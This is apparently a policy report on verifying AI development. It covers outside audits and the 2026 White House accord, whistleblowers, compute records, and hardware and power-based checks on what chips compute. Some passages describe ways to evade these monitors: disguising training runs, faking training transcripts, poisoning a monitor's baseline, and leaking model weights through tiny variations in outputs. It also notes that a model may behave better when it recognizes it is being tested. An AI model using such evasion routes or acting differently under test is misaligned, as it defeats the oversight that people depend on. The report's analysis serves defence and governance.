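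Testers need enough time, a version of the model without its usual safeguards and, ideally, a view of its reasoning. Even then, they will miss rare behavior. If a model does something dangerous in one session out of 10,000, a tester who runs 1,000 sessions has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it, but it would happen many times across millions of users. A model may also recognize a test and behave better than usual.

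The developer could also give testers one version of the model and release another. Comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the two versions' weights would expose the switch, provided that someone could take the second fingerprint from the servers that customers use. No test of a finished model can show how much compute went into it, whether the company is training another, or who has access to the weights.

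### Employees who report problems

An employee may know about a hidden model, a skipped test or a manager who softened a report, and needs no special access to find out. Whistleblowers are therefore the best check on deliberate concealment, which an auditor might never think to look for.

Whistleblowers take a large personal risk. In May 2024 reporters revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce these terms. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But the law protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who orders chips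 and notices an undeclared cluster would have to rely on general labor law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking.

Money could offset some of the risk that whistleblowers take. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. Thirty percent of SB 53's maximum fine for one violation would be $300,000, which may be less than a senior AI researcher earns in a year. A legal defense fund and a government office whose staff understand the complaint may encourage more reports than a reward would.

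An allegation still needs checking, since an employee may know only part of what happened or be in a dispute with the company. As AI agents do more of the research, fewer employees may know enough about a particular training run to notice that something is wrong and report it.

### Cloud bills, chip purchases and power use

Suppliers keep records for their own reasons, so a company would find these harder to alter than its own records. Suppose a developer reports 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its largest model, just under California's threshold, but its cloud bills show that it used 50,000 H100s for 120 days. At 40 percent utilization, those chips could have done about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The unexplained 1.2 × 10²⁶ would be enough to train an unreported model above the threshold.

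A developer's computing bills can exceed the cost of its reported training runs for innocent reasons, because developers also use a great deal of compute on experiments, failed runs and serving customers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that a minority of it went to the final training runs of released models. Bills therefore give an upper limit on training compute, often well above the actual amount. An auditor can use them to disprove a claim that a company lacks the chips for a large run, and to decide which months of logs to request.

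Chip purchases show how much computing a company can do, but not how much it does. Power data can show whether a site was busy. If each H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 50,000 of them need about 70 megawatts. But an inspector must know the type of chip, because a B200 does about 1.6 times as much computing per watt of rated power as an H100. Power data from one site also may not cover all of a company's work, since the company can use several sites or rent capacity through a subsidiary.

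Officials would need legal access to all three sets of records and someone to combine them. Some suppliers are not neutral because they have invested in their customers, as Amazon and Google have in Anthropic and Microsoft has in OpenAI. Companies such as Google and Meta run much of their AI on their own chips, so there is no outside cloud bill to inspect for that work. Financial auditors already check what listed companies spend on computing, and a regulator could ask developers to have the same auditors break that spending down by model.

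### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign it.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published some after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

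| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

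Auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could keep all its December promises without anyone having checked any of its claims. The companies will also hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Because those standards are internal, an auditor could end up certifying that a company meets weak standards it set for itself.

None of the dated commitments requires a company to give the auditor's findings to the government, so the government might learn only that an audit took place. Officials could ask for the findings, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force.

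The accord is still more specific than the commitments that seven companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. Some of those commitments also called for outside oversight but didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, as O'Brien and Miller reported at the time. The new accord has deadlines and a board committee, but it doesn't specify the auditor either.

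### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different audits. Desai would require assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose business ties before they start, and submit their work to independent quality review. A firm's verdict on controls it helped design is open to doubt. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from such rules, but accountants adopted similar ones for good reasons.

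Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's criteria for independent evaluators, which include expertise in frontier models, no shares in the company and no financial dependence on it. Anthropic has given a METR team access similar to an employee's and is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture. METR meets the financial criteria fairly well. Accenture is a harder case because it has a large business helping clients use Anthropic's models.

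Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors represent a regulator, and a bank can't send them away.

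The point about authority seems the strongest. METR published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, so its social ties did not prevent criticism. But it noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on the developer for data. Staffing is also a limit. The Anthropic assessment took about half a person-year for one main question at one company, so repeating it at all six signatories would take about three person-years.

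A law could solve more of this problem than better promises from developers could. The FRONTIER Act would license outside verifiers. Congress could also let the licensing agency assign a verifier to each developer, paid from a fee shared by all developers. Developers then could not choose a lenient verifier or dismiss a strict one. They would lose some control over who sees their secrets, so they should be able to object to a verifier that also works for a competitor.

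The government should also receive the unredacted findings. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because competitors could use it, but that is a weak reason to withhold it from a few cleared officials. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full assessment. That could work once, but a standing requirement to file each audit with a secure office would be faster and less adversarial.

### How much assurance an audit can give

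Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. With limited assurance, the auditor makes some inquiries and states that nothing suggested a serious error. With reasonable assurance, the auditor tests much more of the evidence and states that the claim is correct in all important respects. AI audits rarely use these terms, and readers can easily mistake limited assurance for reasonable assurance.

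A regulator could demand reasonable assurance for facts that leave records, such as the compute used in a training run, the date employees began using a model, or who could copy its weights. For security controls, it should ask for evidence that they kept working over several months, since a control can pass on the day of the audit and be switched off the next week. Desai points to a new commercial offering for AI agents that combines an established type of security audit with quarterly technical testing.

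No auditor can give the same assurance that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. Cotra proposes that outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the evaluator. Two evaluators who publish their disagreement may be more useful to a government than one who certifies that the risk is low.

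## Verifying what chips are used for

METR could study Anthropic's training records because Anthropic invited it to. Rival governments would give each other much less access. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. An American inspector at a declared Chinese data center would want to know whether its chips had been used in a forbidden training run. The owner would want to prove that they had not, without handing over its code, training data or model. Researchers call this problem workload verification.

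An inspector would learn very little from a visit alone. A forbidden training run uses the same hardware as a permitted one, and once it ends the owner can copy the weights elsewhere and use the chips for other work. Inspectors therefore need records made while the chips are running.

### Snapshots, transcripts and random checks

Many later proposals build on a scheme from Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model from DeepMind. It has four steps:

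1. Each chip keeps a log. At random moments, about once every ten days, the chip's firmware briefly pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights that is in its memory. The owner stores the copy, and the chip keeps only a hash, a short code calculated from it. Changing even one weight would give a different hash, so the owner can't substitute another copy later.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run. It contains the settings, the training data in order and a series of checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights at different stages.
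3. An inspector picks chips at random from a chip registry, confirms their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the hashes. For every hash, the owner must produce a transcript that explains it.
4. The inspector tests the transcript by re-running short pieces of it. A computer starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training steps up to the next one and compares the results. They should nearly match, with small differences from hardware noise.

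The re-run takes place in a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides have secured and cut off from the outside world. The owner loads the transcript there, and the cluster reports only whether the transcript is genuine and whether the run followed the rules, so the inspector never sees the data or the weights.

The sampling works as it does for missing chips, except that the inspector is looking for at least one chip with an incriminating snapshot. The general formula is:

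checks = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)

Here p is the desired chance of detection and q is the share of chips that hold such a snapshot. For example, an owner with 100,000 H100s who secretly trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days would need about 3,800 of the chips running at full rated speed. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 percent of the 3,800 will log at least one that month, so q is about 3.6 percent. For a 90 percent chance of detection, the inspector has to check about 62 chips a month. A real run would be less efficient, so it would need more chips and be easier to catch. Spreading the run over more months hardly helps the owner, because the inspector also gets more months to find it.

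Shavit calculated the number of checks per year for several cases:

| Size of the training run | One owner with 100,000 H100s | 10 million H100s worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²³ FLOP, like OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

The number of checks rises with the number of chips and falls with the size of the run. These figures apply to runs of at least twice the legal limit, because a snapshot from the first half of such a run could also have come from a run that stayed within the limit.

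A treaty inspectorate would have to plan for all the world's AI chips, since a government could split one run among several companies. Shavit estimated that catching runs of 10²⁵ FLOP across 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 checks a year. That would require 232 inspectors doing 1,000 checks each. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, which would double the number of inspectors needed if those chips were also three times as fast as an H100. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would then reduce the number to about 46.

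Staffing is manageable, but it is much harder to be sure that a transcript is genuine. Shavit's scheme needs a test that a dishonest owner can't pass even by spending more on a false transcript than on the original run. Nobody had such a test in 2023, and researchers had already fooled the earlier methods that the scheme builds on. Shavit suggests that owners commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they can't yet know which weights the chips will log. This works poorly for reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on far more than in 2023, because the model produces much of its own training data during training.

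The scheme also covers only chips with suitable firmware. Many older chips lack the necessary security features, and Shavit would exempt some newer ones because nobody could reliably tell AI training from other workloads, such as climate modeling.

### Signed reports from the chip

The signed reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence uses to check that a chip is genuine could also help verify its workloads. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, the signature depends on the chip's firmware as well as its identity. When a GPU starts up, it combines the secret key in its circuits with measurements of its firmware to create a second key, which signs the reports.

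The same system keeps cloud customers' data encrypted while the chip processes it. A similar signed report from the main processor shows which software the machine loaded at launch. In 2025 the system didn't yet work across several GPUs, so it couldn't be used for large training runs. On Blackwell chips, it also encrypts the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

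A signed report is good evidence of what software a machine started with. If both sides had examined that software and knew that it counted operations or logged snapshots, the report would also support a claim about training. A report that an unknown program is running on genuine hardware provides almost no evidence about compliance with the treaty.

Both governments would also have to trust Nvidia, which designs the chips and issues the certificates, and China would have good reason not to. The United States would worry that the Chinese owner could tamper with the chips in its building. Shavit notes that security experts generally expect someone with unlimited physical access to a chip to be able to defeat such protections. The attack would probably leave visible damage, so signed reports work best if an inspector sometimes looks at the chips.

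### Recognizing training by its power use

A power meter on the outside of a chip or building doesn't rely on what the owner's software reports. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Training stands out mainly because power dips briefly when the chip updates the model's weights.

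Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways. After being trained on other disguises, the classifier caught at least 99 percent of the recordings for three of the four. It caught only 48 to 88 percent for the last one, but adding a rule to detect the dip raised that to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so an owner who used them would need more chips or more time.

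Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach, training a monitor only on permitted work and having it flag anything else. Inspectors therefore didn't have to anticipate every way to disguise forbidden work. On one H200, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

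That is impressive for one chip, but 100,000 chips with the same false alarm rate would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A practical system would have to look for many chips raising alarms together, as they would in a large training run. It would also have to learn from an accurate recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves out some permitted work, the monitor raises constant false alarms, which reveal the mistake. If the owner secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as permitted and later miss it without any visible sign. Kimpson found that testing the monitor with known training exposes some of these failures but not all.

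One meter for a whole building would be cheaper and easier to guard. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tracked this rhythm using a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that still works when the rhythm drifts. The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1 percent false alarm rate, and needed only two meter readings a second.

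The most effective of eight disguises avoided detection in up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of disguised runs. In small training experiments, the disguise required roughly two to four times as much compute to reach the same result. But all the power data came from a simulation, and other kinds of computing whose power use has a similar rhythm would also be flagged.

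These meters would be most useful at a site that had promised to do no training. At a site allowed to do some training, the inspector would also need to determine how much, which is hard to do well with power data alone. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power data limits hidden computation only weakly unless the inspector can also re-run the declared work.

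The sensors could go into existing buildings, though none of these studies estimates how long that would take. Both sides would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the meter. The owner would also worry about spying, because researchers have used similar signals to recover the design and even the weights of AI models. Two readings a second from an entire building would probably reveal much less than a fast sensor on every chip.

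Network traffic also gives clues about what chips are used for. Ansari reports that classifiers using power, network and chip-activity data from cooperative cloud sites have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. The classifiers become less accurate when a customer splits training among several cloud providers.

### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

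An inspector could check what chips are used for by recording the data that goes in and out of the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway that would sit on every data cable between an AI cluster and the outside world. The gateway calculates hashes of all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the owner keeps the original data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the owner delivers the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared work and checks that it gives the same output.

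The arithmetic is the same as for inspecting chips. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false record, regardless of the volume of traffic.

The main advance over the earlier designs is that the two sides don't have to agree on a processor they both trust. Each runs its own equipment and checks the other's through optical splitters, simple glass parts that send a copy of the light down a second fiber. The owner can see that the inspector receives only hashes. The gateway rewrites unused parts of each message and sends messages on a fixed schedule, so that neither side can easily hide information in them. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the gateway needs.

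The design requires both governments to trust that the gateway is the only way out, which means guarding the building against hidden cables and radio transmitters. It is meant to stop the owner from getting the results of forbidden work out, and doesn't directly show that no such work took place inside. That would protect the treaty against a secretly trained model that the owner wanted to use elsewhere, but not fully against one that did valuable work inside and needed to send out only a few short answers.

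The largest known gap is that the same model can answer the same question slightly differently for innocent technical reasons, and a dishonest owner could hide information in those differences. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Software that makes a model's answers exactly repeatable would close most of this gap, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published some. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated part of the gateway in software, but nobody has demonstrated it in hardware.

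### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious design would build verification into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second chip called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions to or from the AI chip would pass through this processor. If someone opened the case, the processor would erase its secret keys and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

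Guarantee processors in thousands of servers could combine their records and sign a simple statement, for example that a model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The other government would learn that the training compute was below the limit, but not exactly how much the developer had used or how it had trained the model. The same hardware could prove that a model had passed a certain test without revealing the model or, in some designs, the test.

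Both sides would have to trust the design and the factory. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose publishing the whole design, letting each government's experts examine it, and taking some finished devices apart to confirm that they match it. This would require less trust from China than relying on Nvidia would, but the factories would still need international monitoring.

The processor could also enforce rules. It could stop a large training run unless several governments had approved it, or block a chip that had not installed an update in the past three months. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of separate security blocks on each chip, so that an attacker couldn't disable the switch by defeating one of them. Ansari reports that 10,000 such blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100.

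Few states would let a rival share control of an off-switch for their data centers. Petrie and colleagues point out that devices limited to verification would give governments no new power to coerce anyone, and a first treaty would probably have to start with such devices. Even perfect devices couldn't always distinguish harmful uses from legitimate ones, because a model that searches software for weaknesses does the same computation whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them.

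Nobody has built a complete system. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes versions ranging from new hardware to firmware or software changes. Early versions could use existing network cards as guarantee processors and rely on locks, seals and cameras to reveal tampering.

### Which methods are ready

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale. A mechanism is deployable now if a working prototype or product exists, and near-term if it needs engineering but no basic research. It requires research and development if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and it is speculative if there is no clear way to build it. Where sources differed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, gave estimates in years instead of ratings.

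| Mechanism | Estimate | Whose estimate | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Deployable now | Ansari | They leave out companies' own chips |
| Finding large clusters by power use | Deployable now | Ansari | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Classifying what chips are doing | Deployable now with honest owners, near-term with dishonest ones | Ansari | Owners can disguise their work |
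| Operation counters on the chip | Requires research and development | Ansari | No working prototype |
| Weight snapshots on the chip | 1 to 5 years | Scher and Thiergart | Depends on the chip's own security |
| Proof that a transcript is genuine | 1 to 3 years | Scher and Thiergart | Researchers have fooled related methods |
| Network gateway | A few months for a demonstration device | Cankaya and colleagues | Information hidden in models' answers |
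| Flexible guarantees | Several years | Petrie and colleagues | Must resist tampering by a state |

Most of the mechanisms described as "deployable now" work only if the chip's owner is honest. A treaty has to assume that the owner might cheat with a government's help.

The ratings can also change quickly. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that no published study gave false alarm rates for detecting training from power data. By the end of November, results were available from a simulated data center and a real chip. These results don't make power monitoring ready for a treaty, but they suggest that modest research funding could change some of the other ratings too.

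### How a treaty could combine the methods

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the think tank RAND, divides the problem into declared and undeclared computing. It proposes six largely independent layers of evidence: security features on the chips, network taps, outside sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It describes whistleblower programs as ready to use, though their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Without much more research, owners could probably get around the technical layers.

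Under the agreement between the United States and China, each government might declare its data centers and chips, and the other would compare the list with production records. Inspectors would visit at short notice and check a random sample of serial numbers. Power meters would monitor sites declared as inference-only. At training sites, the owner would keep transcripts, and a jointly guarded cluster would re-run samples of them. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would look for anything missing from the list.

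If three methods each missed a violation 30 percent of the time, and they failed independently, all three would miss it 2.7 percent of the time. But their failures would often be related, because a government that controls the building housing the chips could interfere with several methods at once. Adding a method outside that government's control, especially foreign intelligence, therefore improves detection more than adding another sensor in the same building.

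At some sites, it will remain impossible to verify what chips are used for. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require owners to switch off the chips at these sites, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. This fallback is crude but useful, because checking that a chip is off is much easier than checking what it is computing. It would also be expensive for owners, which would give them a strong reason to help develop better verification methods.

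Verification doesn't need to be perfect for an agreement to hold. Petrie and colleagues used a simple game-theory model to ask when a state would do better to comply than to cheat. In the model, the agreement is stable if the other side would detect cheating early enough to keep the cheater's chance of winning the race at 75 percent or less. The states must also believe that an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and must value victory at less than 1.5 times the existing balance of power. Real governments don't calculate like this, but the model shows that the speed of detection matters, since proof that arrived a year after a rival finished its AI model would be of little use.

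### Undeclared chips

Every technical method above works only on chips the inspector knows about. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that devices in declared data centers provide no information about what happens in undeclared ones, so governments could fear that a race was continuing in secret.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the measures in eight treaty proposals and sorts them into three tasks: controlling known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. The proposals concentrate on controlling known chips. The paper also examines how small a facility could become before each task failed. It finds that known chips could still be controlled, if necessary by cutting the power, and that new chips could still be tracked because so few factories make them. Finding hidden chips would fail first,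 because small data centers look like ordinary buildings.

Satellites reliably find data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 40 percent utilization, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days and 10²⁶ FLOP in less than ten months. So a data center at the limit of satellite detection could be used to break the treaty within a year.

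Sales records help more than satellites do. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. If 1 percent of the total stayed hidden and were used together, those chips, about 200,000 H100s, could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in two weeks. Smuggled chips make tracing harder because their buyers have spent years concealing them.

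The problem of hidden chips should shrink over time if new chips can't go missing, since the hidden ones will wear out and become outdated. But developers will also learn to do more with less compute. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell faster than the compute available from hidden chips, the treaty would become harder to verify every year.

### Restrictions on research

Better training methods could eventually make any fixed compute limit useless, so some proposals would also restrict research into such methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance and ranks them by informally weighing their benefits against their drawbacks. The drawbacks include loss of privacy and the research still needed, and the benefits depend on how well a method would work against secret state projects, established companies and rogue academics.

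Monitoring chips is much less helpful for detecting research into new AI methods. According to a study that Scher cites, researchers developed about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s, which fit in a single server. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Testing whether an idea works at full scale takes far more chips, so the later stages of research would be easier to detect.

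Scher therefore relies mainly on people. For finding secret projects, Scher ranks whistleblowers first and intelligence on known high-risk groups second. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview many of them. For companies that admit to related work, Scher's first choice is an AI system that reads their code and reports only possible violations. Inspectors would have to make sure the system received all the code and that nobody could trick it. The next choice is full-time auditors, like the inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

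These methods would be far more intrusive than counting chips. AI systems may also soon do most AI research. Inspectors couldn't count on an AI system's conscience, and it would have no family that needs asylum, but governments could monitor its work more closely than they could lawfully monitor a person's.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Proposals for verifying chip use are usually modeled on nuclear inspections, with good reason. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power plant or a bomb, much as the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Both technologies depend on rare equipment that governments can track. States have also accepted intrusive inspections to get the same assurance about a rival. Under the START treaties, Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles.

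The largest difference between nuclear and AI inspections is how long the evidence lasts. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and the uranium stays enriched. The power studies show that running chips leave some physical trace that separates permitted from prohibited computation, although *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says that a data center holds none. That trace is gone once the chips stop unless someone has recorded it, so AI inspectors would need continuous monitoring where nuclear inspectors can sometimes rely on visits.

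AI models can also be copied, so stealing one doesn't leave a shortfall in the inventory as stealing uranium does. Physics roughly fixes how much uranium a bomb needs, but the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. A nuclear treaty can therefore use the same quantities for decades, while governments would have to renegotiate the limits in an AI treaty every few years.

Missile treaties may be a better guide to protecting secrets. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors kept a permanent watch outside former missile factories. They could weigh and scan departing vehicles but couldn't look inside them or enter the factories. A network gateway applies the same idea to data.

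Nuclear inspectors have also had trouble with undeclared sites. Until 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons program while the IAEA regularly inspected its declared sites. Governments later agreed to rules that let inspectors look more widely, but many countries took years to accept them. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which cannot refuse. No member has used this power, perhaps because a false accusation would be embarrassing. An AI treaty would need to include the same right from the start, and governments would need to be willing to use it before they were certain of a violation.

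## Weighing oversight against its costs to innovation

Monitoring takes companies money and time. It can also make them lose customers and expose their secrets, and it gives officials information and powers they could misuse. Supporters tend to talk about smuggled chips, while opponents talk about paperwork. R Street complains that analysts have shown that chip tracking is feasible but have done little work on its trade-offs, and the same is true of most rules on models.

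### Finding the break-even point

It is usually much easier to estimate what a measure costs than how much harm it prevents. A useful way to start is therefore to ask how much harm it would have to prevent to be worth its cost:

break-even reduction in yearly risk = yearly cost ÷ cost of the harm

A rule that costs $10 million a year and guards against a $1 billion accident breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of that accident by one percentage point. Anyone who thinks the chance was only half a percent without the rule can reject it. Smuggling happens constantly, so rules against it are better judged by their cost per chip kept out of China.

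| Cost | How to measure it | Evidence on chip location checks | Evidence on model reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cost | Staff, equipment and audits | Several estimates | No good figure |
| Delay | Days that a sale or release has to wait | No good figure | Legal deadlines, but no measured delays |
| Burden on small firms | Cost as a share of revenue | No good figure | Who the laws cover, but not what they spend |
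| Exposed secrets | What a spy could do with the file | No good figure | No good figure |
| Lost sales | Orders that go to rivals because of the measure | Sales data, with many other causes mixed in | No good figure |
| Government power | What a hostile official could do, and who could stop it | Past cases only | Past cases only |

Only the costs that a measure adds should count. For instance, sending the government a copy of existing billing records costs a cloud company much less than setting up new records would. Exposed secrets and government power can't sensibly be priced, but leaving them out would be a mistake.

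### What location checks cost directly

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a 2025 paper critical of mandatory tracking, estimates that the necessary firmware would cost under $1 million and that 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia's data-center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, which is enough to cover a year of the 500-server network about every 15 minutes.

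These figures leave out most of the human work. CSIS expects companies to need audits, incident response plans, and coordination between their engineers, lawyers and sales staff. Following up on missing replies could cost as much as the servers. If 5,000 chips a month fail to reply for innocent reasons, and each takes two hours to sort out at $100 an hour, this would cost $12 million a year. Tech Policy Press objects that honest companies would pay for this while smugglers kept smuggling. Honest companies would do most of the paperwork, but their missing replies would also be the easiest to explain.

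Requiring new hardware would be far more expensive. CSIS reports that major design changes usually take two to three years and that designing a leading AI chip already costs more than $500 million. These delays and costs are a good reason to begin with firmware and inspections, as the later versions of the Chip Security Act would allow.

### The H20 dispute

The bigger worry is lost sales. Nvidia's data-center business brings in about $430 billion a year at its current rate, so losing even 1 percent of it would cost about $4.3 billion, hundreds of times the cost of the servers. Industry's best argument is that customers won't trust a chip that reports to a foreign government, and that this has already happened in China.

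On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, the company's chip for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the announcement, which gave two reasons: American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature. Neither reason shows that the H20 contained such technology.

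China's Cybersecurity Law allowed fines of at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for a company that failed to fix security flaws or tell users about them. A formal security review would have been much more serious. The American memory maker Micron failed such a review in 2023, less than two months after it began, and some operators of critical infrastructure in China had to remove Micron's products.

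Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denied that its chips had any of these features and argued that they never should. It cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government built-in access and that researchers found to have fundamental flaws. Nvidia did accept optional software that the customer controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone. The distinction is sensible, but the company has since blurred it by making its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for some overseas customers.

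### Whether tracking drives buyers to Chinese suppliers

Nvidia has lost much of its share of the Chinese market. Huang told the Associated Press that the company had about 95 percent before the export controls. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) cites the research firm Bernstein, which estimated Nvidia's share at about 40 percent in 2025 and forecast 8 percent for 2026. The research firm IDC found a smaller fall, to 34 percent in the first half of 2026, with Huawei at 28 percent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

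The true figure is uncertain. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese report on the IDC data, notes that IDC didn't specify which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they included the advanced B200 and B300. In its forecast for the quarter after October, Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-center computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). However, all the sources agree on the direction. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips in the half-year, about 530,000 fewer than a year before. Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, an increase roughly half the size of Nvidia's decline.

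It is hard to blame tracking for this. No law required location checks on AI chips, and as of February 2026 Tang and Tran thought that Nvidia's location software worked only on Blackwell-class chips, which are newer than the H20. Both governments also limited Chinese buyers' choices. The American government banned the H20, then allowed it again. Chinese officials reportedly told companies to avoid foreign chips unless strictly necessary, and sometimes approved imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, in what Tang and Tran describe as a "70:30" ratio. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) lists American restrictions, Chinese promotion of local chips and the need for import approval as causes, but doesn't mention tracking.

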